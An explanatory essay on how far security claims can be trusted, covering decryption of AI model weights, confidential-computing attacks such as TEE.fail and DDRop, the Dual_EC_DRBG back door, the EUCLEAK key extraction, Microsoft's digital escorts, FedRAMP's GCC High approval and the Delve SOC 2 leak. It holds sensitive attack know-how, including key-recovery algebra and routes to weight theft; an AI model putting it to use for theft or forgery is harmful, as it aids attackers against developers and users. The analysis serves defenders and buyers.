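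A provider without keys can still come under pressure to change its system. Apple's Advanced Data Protection extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a user stores in iCloud, its online storage service. Without it, Apple holds the keys to much of that data and can answer legal orders. In January 2025 the British government reportedly issued a secret order for a way into encrypted iCloud data worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature for new British users the following month, so two people with identical iPhones can now have different protection, as MacAnorak (2026) points out in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*. Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, quotes Apple's explanation that it cannot turn the feature off for existing users. Apple plans instead to give them a deadline to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their accounts. A provider's claim that only the customer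 can decrypt their data may therefore be true when the customer signs up and stop being true later.

### Model weights have to be decrypted to run

Encryption at rest protects an AI developer's weights against someone who steals a disk or copies a backup, as long as the key is stored separately. But the model cannot run while its weights are stored as an encrypted file.

When a server starts up, it fetches the encrypted weights and sends a request to the key service under its own machine account. The key service checks that the account has permission and unlocks the data key. The server then decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips, where they stay for as long as the model runs. Some hardware can keep them encrypted in memory too, but ordinary encryption at rest protects only the stored copy. A popular model runs day and night on many machines, so usable copies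 of its weights exist at all times.

Knowing which people and processes can trigger decryption is therefore more useful than knowing whether the developer encrypts the weights. The server's account can trigger it, so anyone who can act through that account can too, without breaking the encryption or even seeing a key. This includes an engineer who can start a job under the account and a programmer who can change the code it runs. An administrator can get the same access by giving another account the permission. An AI agent working with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, and so can an intruder with the engineer's password.

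Even the strictest of the four arrangements doesn't solve this for a developer that rents its computers. If the developer encrypts a backup before uploading it, the cloud provider can't read that copy, but the provider's machines can't run it either. An external key service lets the developer stop more servers from loading the weights, but it doesn't remove them from servers that have already loaded them.

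An engineer who can trigger decryption may also be unable to take the weights away. A developer can let an engineer start a job that uses the weights but give the job no way to send them anywhere. The restricted interfaces that RAND asks for at SL3 are meant to do this. Two companies could both truthfully say that they encrypt their weights at rest, even if one lets 500 engineers run any program on the decrypted weights and the other lets only ten engineers start approved programs, with a colleague's agreement each time.

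## Confidential computing and the owner of the machine

A developer that rents servers has to decrypt its model's weights on someone else's machine. The cloud provider's administrators control the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines (separate computers simulated on one server), and can ordinarily use it to copy anything in memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. The processor also signs a report of what software the virtual machine is running, called a remote attestation, which outsiders can check before they send any secrets.

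Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this protection for a server's main processor. NVIDIA extends it to GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) states that computing on data without decrypting it is not yet practical at the scale AI needs. The hardware therefore has to guard the decrypted weights.

### Loading weights onto a rented GPU

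Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic set out a design for this. On a server with an NVIDIA GPU, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them to cloud storage and keeps the key in its own key service.
2. The cloud provider starts a protected virtual machine with a small loading program inside. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it starts.
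3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a key for the traffic between them, and the GPU supplies its own signed report that it is genuine and runs approved firmware.
4. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends the key service an attestation containing the fingerprint and the public key.
5. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved program. Only then does it send the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
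6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory, which the rest of the server cannot read.

An administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted data. If the administrator swaps in a different loading program, the fingerprint changes, so the key service does not send the key.

Large models need several GPUs, and the protection of data moving between them depends on the hardware generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that data travels unencrypted between the GPUs in a protected eight-GPU Hopper server. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

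The developer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, but it still has to trust quite a few others:

| Party | What it could do if dishonest or hacked |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Sign false attestations, or sell chips that leak |
| Hardware suppliers and shippers | Tamper with parts before they reach the data centre |
| Authors of the loading program and the software it uses | Include code that sends the weights elsewhere |
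| Whoever turns the source code into the finished program | Add code that nobody reviewed |
| Whoever runs the key service or can change its rules | Release the key to an unprotected machine |
| Any outside service that checks attestations | Approve a false one |
| Anyone who can open the server | Read or alter what passes between processor and memory |

A developer can reduce some of these risks. For example, if several parties build the loading program from the same source code and get identical results, none of them has to trust the others' build. The developer also has to keep the key service out of the cloud provider's control, as with any other encrypted files.

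### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's processor and its memory. Someone has to open the server to install it. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Attackers can get at protected data and corrupt it |
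| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Attackers obtain a key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attackers obtain Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD virtual machines |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM device behaves normally at first and turns malicious later, so startup checks don't detect it.

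*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a design compromise. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a weaker form of encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Patterns in the data therefore remain visible after encryption, much as they did in Zoom's video encryption. The server versions also dropped the protection against someone replacing current data with an older copy.

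These weaknesses mattered less when few people could watch a server's memory traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues watched the traffic for under $1,000 using second-hand parts. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the machine's owner can have anyway.

The attacks do the most damage to attestation. The WireTap researchers extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang and colleagues took one from a TDX machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that describes any software on any computer. In the example above, the key service would receive a valid signature and an approved fingerprint, and would send its key to a machine with no protection.

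Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran GPU programs unprotected while passing the checks. Tapping the server's memory, without tapping the GPU's, was enough to make the GPU's attestation worthless to a customer.

A thief may not have to touch the server that holds the weights. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, a signing key from a server the thief bought second-hand would work. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, and a cloud provider could easily have both.

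### The chipmakers' replies

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It had responded similarly to the Battering RAM team a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Intel also considers such attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues, and has indicated that no software update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

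AMD disclosed this exclusion in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, so buyers who read the paper knew about it. A company can still fix flaws that its threat model excludes. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a different flaw that required physical access to exploit, even though it noted in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that this flaw was also outside the threat model.

NVIDIA's wording is harder to defend. In a 2023 post, *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, it told software companies that its H100 GPUs protect their models "even from someone with physical access to the deployment infrastructure". The post was still online in November 2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is worded more carefully, covering "basic" physical attacks and excluding "sophisticated" ones. But it gives interposers on DDR memory as an example of an attack the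 system should withstand. NVIDIA had already set the same goal in the paper's 2023 version.

The white paper also leaves the encryption of the server's memory to the processor makers, so NVIDIA was promising a protection for the whole system that Intel and AMD exclude from their part of it. As a design goal, this was too optimistic, but the 2023 post states it as fact, which is false for servers whose processors these attacks can break.

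### When the owner of the building is the attacker

Chipmakers can reasonably say that guarding a server is the data centre's job. That answer works for a customer who trusts the cloud provider and worries about hackers, but much less well for one who bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud, which defeats the purpose for such a customer. Schneier (2025) makes the same objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

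Schneier is right about the customers who were promised protection from the provider itself, but the technology still removes a good deal of risk. To fit an interposer, a technician has to get into the building, open a particular server and leave a device inside, which an administrator on another continent can't do. A large cloud company that stole a customer's weights would risk its whole business, so a bribed technician, or a government that orders the provider to cooperate in secret, seems a more realistic threat. For either of them, $1,000 of equipment is little compared with what the weights are worth.

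As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, RAND's higher security levels, SL4 and SL5, require protected hardware that also resists physical attacks and that generates and stores the key to the weights internally. A developer therefore can't reach SL4 with only the memory encryption in current Intel or AMD servers.

Physical controls can partly make up for this. The key service can accept attestations only from a list of processors confirmed to be in a secure building, which makes a signing key from a second-hand server useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks are introducing such lists or similar location checks. Inside the building, locked cages, cameras, seals on the server cases and a rule against working on a server alone would make it harder to install an interposer unnoticed.

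If the cloud provider employs the guards and draws up the list of processors, these controls protect the developer from intruders and perhaps from a single dishonest technician, but not from the provider. To guard against the provider, the developer needs its own cage, seals and people watching, or an outside inspector who doesn't answer to the provider.

### New attacks in 2026

A device published in September 2026 removed some of the practical difficulties. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap DDR5 interposer that a person can install in minutes. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed. It drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. It works against Intel TDX, the server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and on TDX the researchers used it to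 forge attestations. The attacker must also control the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

Two other attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD sells SEV-SNP to stop malicious hypervisors, so the exclusion of physical attacks doesn't apply here. Locks and cameras don't help either, so customers depend on AMD's fixes and on their key services refusing machines without those fixes.

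Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking a chip. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker can divert a connection so that a user checks a genuine server but sends data to a malicious one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

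### How far developers use it for weights

Confidential inference means running a model inside protected hardware. It can protect users' prompts, the model's weights or both, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the two protections are independent. Google Cloud, for example, has tools that keep a user's prompts encrypted until they reach the protected environment. A company can therefore truthfully advertise confidential inference even if its cloud provider can read the weights.

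Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic cover both aims in their paper. For the most dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights out of reach of even the developer from the start of training. But the paper proposes a design and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude. The design covers only running finished models, and they note that an insecure backup could defeat it.

Some companies use confidential computing to protect model weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises, and Deepgram, which does the same for voice models. The list doesn't show what share of any developer's servers is protected. Speed is probably not the main obstacle to wider use, since NVIDIA measured protected models running at up to 98% of their normal speed.

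When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer owns the building and employs the technicians. NVIDIA nevertheless says that under its 2026 reference design for such installations, the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights". In *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers, but omits physical attacks from its list of threats the architecture does not protect against.

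NVIDIA also describes a set-up for AI labs that rent whole servers. It keeps the infrastructure owner out, but the lab's own administrators "remain trusted", so it would not stop a thief on the lab's staff.

The AI developer Cohere words its claim more carefully. Its *Security Model* for a service that protects customers' data includes privileged insiders, both at the cloud provider and at Cohere itself, among the attackers the service is meant to stop. It lists attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware as a remaining risk.

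## Product certificates and government cloud approvals

Cohere wrote its own list of the attackers its service should stop, and its customers have to trust that it stops them. A product certificate adds an outside check, but it applies only to a particular version and configuration of the product, tested by a fixed method.

### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as the chips in bank cards and passports. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which sets out what the product protects and against which threats. An approved laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national agency checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

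The German cybersecurity agency BSI (2024) certified eleven variants of one smart-card chip made by Infineon, with listed versions of the firmware and software libraries. The certificate does not extend to other versions, or to chips from another factory, without further investigation. The testing laboratory found no attack that a highly capable attacker could carry out, provided that customers follow all of Infineon's security instructions. Because attack methods improve over time, the certificate expires in 2029, and BSI recommends a yearly reassessment for users who need current results. BSI also wrote that the certificate is not an endorsement and carries no warranty.

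FIPS 140 is a narrower American standard that covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, checks the tests and issues a numbered certificate. Federal agencies that need encryption must use validated modules, and NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted.

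Sellers and NIST's public database use several terms that are easy to confuse:

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| FIPS 140 validated | An accredited laboratory tested this version of the module, and NIST's programme issued a certificate number |
| FIPS 140 Inside | The product contains a validated module, but the validation does not cover whether the product uses it correctly |
| FIPS 140 compliant | The seller believes that the product meets the standard, but the product has not gone through validation |
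| Historical | The certificate is old or predates a change in the rules, and may not reflect current guidance |
| Revoked | The certificate is no longer valid |

NIST lets sellers use "compliant" in this sense, so a seller who believes the claim is not lying. But a buyer who thinks "compliant" means "validated" may pay for a product that no outsider has tested. A validation can also come with conditions on how to use the module, and NIST's *Caveats* lists examples. A validation can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the older version, FIPS 140-2, to become historical after 21 September 2026.

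An AI developer could truthfully say that a FIPS-validated module protects the encryption key for its model weights, but the validation would not cover who can use the module to decrypt the weights.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a weak standard

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, and the design of one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, allowed for a back door.

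The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but working back from the result to the number is practically impossible. It also keeps a secret number, s. At each step it does two things:

1. It calculates the point sQ, takes its x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It calculates the point sP and uses its x-coordinate as the next secret number.

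Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d and set P = dQ. From one output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and get a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. The person can use a little more output to identify the right candidate, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

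Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. The standard did not show how P and Q were chosen, so outsiders could not rule out that someone knew d. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had worked to weaken the standard. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from the standard in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA has d, so the deliberate back door remains an allegation, though a well-supported one. The weakness itself follows from the algebra, and intruders exploited the design in firewalls made by the American company Juniper by replacing Q with a point of their own.

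The laboratories missed the back door because they tested only whether a module followed the standard, partly by feeding it set inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. A correct implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG therefore passed with the back door in it. Validation may have made the problem worse. The standard described how to generate alternatives to the published points P and Q, but the OpenSSL project, which makes widely used free encryption software, said it had to use the published points to get its module validated.

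The tests missed even some faults they were meant to catch. In December 2013 OpenSSL disclosed a bug in its validated module that made Dual_EC_DRBG impossible to use. The module had passed the tests despite the bug, and apparently no customer had ever noticed it.

### EUCLEAK, a flaw in certified chips

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the secret key from a YubiKey, a small device people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites. The flaw was in the Infineon chip's own code, where evaluators were supposed to look.

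A YubiKey signs a message from the website with a secret key, d, that is never supposed to leave its Infineon chip. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k and calculates s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N. Here h is a digest of the message, N is a public constant, and r and s form the signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the key: d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

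To calculate k⁻¹, the chip used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depends on the numbers. Roche held a probe over the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signals and worked out the numbers from the timing. Infineon had tried to prevent this by having the chip multiply k by a random number first. But that number had only 32 bits, so a computer could find it among the about four billion possibilities.

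An attacker needs the YubiKey for a few minutes, has to open its case, and may also need the owner's password. Roche estimates that a sufficient set-up costs about €10,000, although he used a more expensive oscilloscope on the YubiKey. The calculations afterwards took him about a day.

Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and survived about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. His chart of the affected chip families adds up to 77 certificates between 2010 and 2024, plus 27 smaller updates to existing certificates. Evaluators tested most of these chips at the highest of five levels of attack testing, and TPMs, the security chips for computers, at the second highest.

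Roche does not explain why they all missed it, but his account suggests some reasons. He quotes a 2020 paper that describes the algorithm as considered safe, and he knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it. Evaluators who work largely from known attacks would have had little reason to try a new one. The attack was also hard to develop. Roche's project lasted two years, with long breaks, and he gave up in 2023 after an early version failed.

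The number of evaluations also makes the scrutiny sound greater than it was, because the eighty evaluations involved far fewer than eighty new searches for flaws. BSI reused some results from 2022 for its September 2024 certificate, and one of the TPMs it certified that October was on its fifth recertification.

Still, unlike Roche, the evaluators could read the source code. He noticed early on that the operation's running time varied, which surprised him in such a sensitive calculation. An evaluator could have noticed the same thing in the code and at least asked Infineon about it.

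Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but owners cannot update older keys. Infineon had a working fix by July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued new certificates for three TPMs with corrected software and continued to analyse other products.

However, buyers would need to check the library version on a certificate as well as its date. BSI issued the certificate described above on 9 September 2024, six days after Roche published his findings. It lists three versions of the relevant Infineon library, two of which Roche (2025) lists as affected in a talk also titled *EUCLEAK*. The certificate holds only if customers follow the instructions for use, which may rule out the risky operation, so the presence of affected versions does not prove that a correctly used chip was vulnerable.

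### Digital escorts at the Defense Department

Governments also set rules for the people who run their cloud services. The US Defense Department's cloud security requirements limited access to its most sensitive unclassified data to US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to maintain the department's systems for nearly a decade.

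Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands into the government's cloud for engineers in China. When something needed fixing, an escort in the United States joined a video call and the engineer sent them the commands. Only the escort was logged in, so Microsoft could say that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", even though an engineer in China chose the commands.

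The arrangement depended on escorts noticing harmful commands, but many lacked the skills to do so. A job advertisement from the contractor Insight Global required a security clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred, with pay starting at $18 an hour. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. The work ranged from firewall changes to software updates, and one escort told ProPublica that nobody could learn enough to check it all. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea".

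Erickson nevertheless thought the damage an engineer could do was limited, and that escorts at least provided a recording and a witness. Microsoft said it trained the escorts, reviewed requests internally and checked code automatically. Indy Crowley, who had presented the idea to federal officials for Microsoft, said hiring only Americans would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. ProPublica identified no attack carried out through the escorts. But NIST's guidance on maintenance in restricted government offices already called for escorts who were "technically qualified", so the weakness was foreseeable.

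Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan that the company had submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that "non-screened personnel" could get access with a screened escort. This was true, but Microsoft did not mention China or say that these people included foreigners working abroad, so an official could read the plan carefully without learning the most important fact. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question".

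Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work in July 2025, days after the practice was first reported. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security. According to ProPublica, he acknowledged that the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but said it had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

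The department tightened those rules in September. ProPublica reported that foreign staff must now come from "non-adversarial countries" and that escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the foreign worker, the worker's country and the commands run. In December Congress went further with a law that bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from "direct or indirect access", according to ProPublica. The word "indirect" matters most, because Microsoft's defence had relied on the engineers having no direct access.

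ProPublica reported that the changes still allow some foreign engineers to work under escort, although Hegseth had written in July that engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. When the law passed, the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the progress of the department's audit and investigation.

An AI developer could have the same problem if it requires a second person to approve every job that uses its model weights. If the approver cannot tell what the job's code does, the developer can truthfully advertise two-person control even though one person could still copy the weights.

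### FedRAMP's approval of GCC High

FedRAMP is meant to save federal agencies from each reviewing the same cloud service. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of online services for highly sensitive unclassified data, even though its reviewers had not received documents they had been requesting for years. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

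The Justice Department had approved GCC High for its own use by early 2020, after an assessor paid by Microsoft examined it. When FedRAMP began its review that April, the reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Without them, the reviewers could not tell who might be able to read the data along the way. Microsoft said diagramming every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that, according to a former reviewer, still left out where data was encrypted and decrypted.

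In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, wrote that staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which examined only two of the many services, email and Teams. The team found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

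FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. The team had reasoned that refusal would affect the agencies already using the service. People familiar with the file told ProPublica that FedRAMP attached a report describing the deficiencies and warning of unknown risks.

Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute but says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. It says that FedRAMP never passed on the 2024 team's criticism and that it has met the conditions of the approval. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, blamed the lack of a standard for the diagrams but conceded, "We were maybe incompetent in how we drew drawings". The missing standard explains some of the confusion, but Amazon and Google had no standard either, and the reviewers said both companies routinely supplied such details.

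Accounts of what the outside assessors told FedRAMP also conflict. A former reviewer alleged that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms hired by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said in general that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's 2024 guidance, which called for an expert programme able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies. Even by the agency's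 description, the GCC High approval looks weak, because FedRAMP's reviewers had concluded that the missing information impaired decisions about risk.

The reviewers' findings mean that FedRAMP did not know whether GCC High was secure, not that it was insecure. FedRAMP approved it largely because so many agencies already depended on it. The rules had helped create that dependence by letting agencies use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so each year of delay made refusal harder. Microsoft also sold GCC High to defence contractors as meeting FedRAMP's requirements before FedRAMP had approved it. Like buyers of "FIPS compliant" products, those customers had to distinguish the seller's belief that the product met the requirements from an outside body's decision that it did.

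### What the certificates and reviews achieved

Certification gives buyers something they can check. Few of Zoom's small business customers could have tested its claim about 256-bit encryption, but anyone can look up a FIPS certificate number and compare the listed version with the one on sale. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptography in the product. A seller whose product is only "compliant" could not truthfully sign that letter.

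The certified Infineon chips also still protected people against phishing, a far more common threat than EUCLEAK, so Roche advised owners to keep using their YubiKeys. To work out which other chips might have the flaw, he used their public certification documents, which list the chip models and library versions.

FedRAMP's reviewers found problems in GCC High, despite how the review ended. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had "uncovered an issue" whenever it managed to see inside a part of the system. An agency that read the attached report would have known to question Microsoft before trusting the service with its data. Without the review, the agency would have had only the assurances of Microsoft and an assessor Microsoft had paid.

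Approval schemes also put companies' statements on record, so prosecutors can check whether they are true. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its flaws from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

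BSI's conditions address the gap between what a certificate covers and what its advertising suggests. A company that advertises a BSI certificate must refer to the full certification report and give customers that report, the security target and the user guidance. It must also tell BSI immediately about any vulnerability that it or anyone else finds later.

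## SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

BSI certifies a fixed version of a product. A company that offers software or an AI model over the internet may change it several times a day, so its business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report instead. This is an accountant's report on the company's own description of its controls, which are the rules and mechanisms that protect its systems. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

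The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion and has no pass mark, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A company can truthfully say it has completed a SOC 2 examination even if its auditor had serious reservations.

### From the company's description to the badge

Suppose an AI company wants a Type II report so that it can sell access to its model to banks.

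1. The company chooses what the examination covers. Of the five categories, only security is compulsory. The others are availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company also chooses the system. The banks care about their own data, so it picks the service that answers their requests and leaves out its research computers, which hold other copies of the model's weights.
2. Management describes the system and lists its controls. The AICPA's criteria set goals, such as limiting access to authorised people, and the company decides how to meet them. One of its controls is that only authorised engineers can reach the servers that run the model. It could meet this with five authorised engineers or with 500.
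3. The company rents its servers from a cloud provider, which it "carves out". The report names the provider, but the auditor does not test the provider's controls. A careful bank has to get the provider's own SOC 2 report and check that the two fit together.
4. The auditor interviews staff, inspects settings and samples records. For example, engineers made 2,000 changes to the servers' access rules during the period, and the auditor checks whether a second engineer approved each of 25 of them.
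5. The auditor writes up the tests and results and gives an opinion. If one of the 25 changes lacked approval, the results list it as an exception, but the opinion can still be favourable.
6. The company shows the report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and puts a SOC 2 badge on its website. As with FedRAMP's outside assessors, it has chosen and paid the auditor itself.

Nobody in this example has lied or cut corners. But a bank that sees only the badge may assume that the auditor checked every copy of the weights, the cloud provider's buildings and the number of engineers with access.

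### What 25 clean records show

Suppose the auditor finds an approval for all 25 changes. If p is the share of all changes that lacked approval, the chance of drawing 25 approved ones at random is about (1 − p)²⁵. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

A perfect sample is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, or about 225 unapproved changes out of 2,000. The true number may well be zero, but if one change in 20 had lacked approval, the sample would still have contained no failures 28% of the time. The auditor would need 299 clean records, about twelve times as many, to bring the upper limit below 1%.

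Twenty-five records may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether the company normally follows its own rules. They are much less reassuring about theft, because a thief may need only one bad change. The sample is also drawn from a list, and if the company takes that list from the system in which engineers request changes, a change made without a request cannot appear in a sample of any size.

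If software blocks every unapproved change and nobody can switch it off, an auditor learns more by testing that software than by reading hundreds of records.

### The leaked Delve drafts

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

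In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, saying that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports had been open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Someone at one of these companies compared notes with other customers and published the results in March under the pseudonym DeepDelver. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of supplying fake evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions and using audit firms that signed without checking.

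The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for one sentence about security software on staff devices and found it in 493. Another sentence, which has a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. The most widely repeated claim, made in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), is that 493 of the drafts were nearly identical. DeepDelver does argue that the drafts differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key roles, but the count of 493 shows only that they shared a sentence.

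Shared sentences in the system description are also the less serious part of the accusation. The company being examined writes that description and may reasonably start from a template. Only the auditor may write the tests, their results and the opinion. DeepDelver found drafts that contained all three before the customer had filled in its description or signed anything. Someone had apparently tried out the system by entering "g" as a company's name, and the draft included an auditor's report on "g". Another draft had one audit firm's cover and a different firm's licence number.

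Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, had supplied its own detailed description, and its draft was the only one without the shared sentence. According to DeepDelver, the draft described the examination as covering all five categories, but the tests covered only security. If so, a customer could have noticed the discrepancy by comparing two parts of the document.

DeepDelver also writes that Delve's software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and that DeepDelver's employer accepted them. The employer later let customers believe it had commissioned a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, when it had only run an automated scan. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, though an anonymous author risks little by making it.

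### 259 reports without an incident

Of the leaked drafts, 259 were for Type II reports. In every one, the auditor's results stated that the company's response to security incidents "could not be tested" because nobody had reported an incident during the period, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time.

DeepDelver gives the period as three months. If each company independently had a 5% chance of a reportable incident in that time, the chance of none among 259 would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 2 in a million. However, the 5% is invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1%, the chance of no incidents would be about 7%. Small companies may also fail to notice incidents, and there may be fewer than 259 separate companies, because some of the files may be duplicates or tests.

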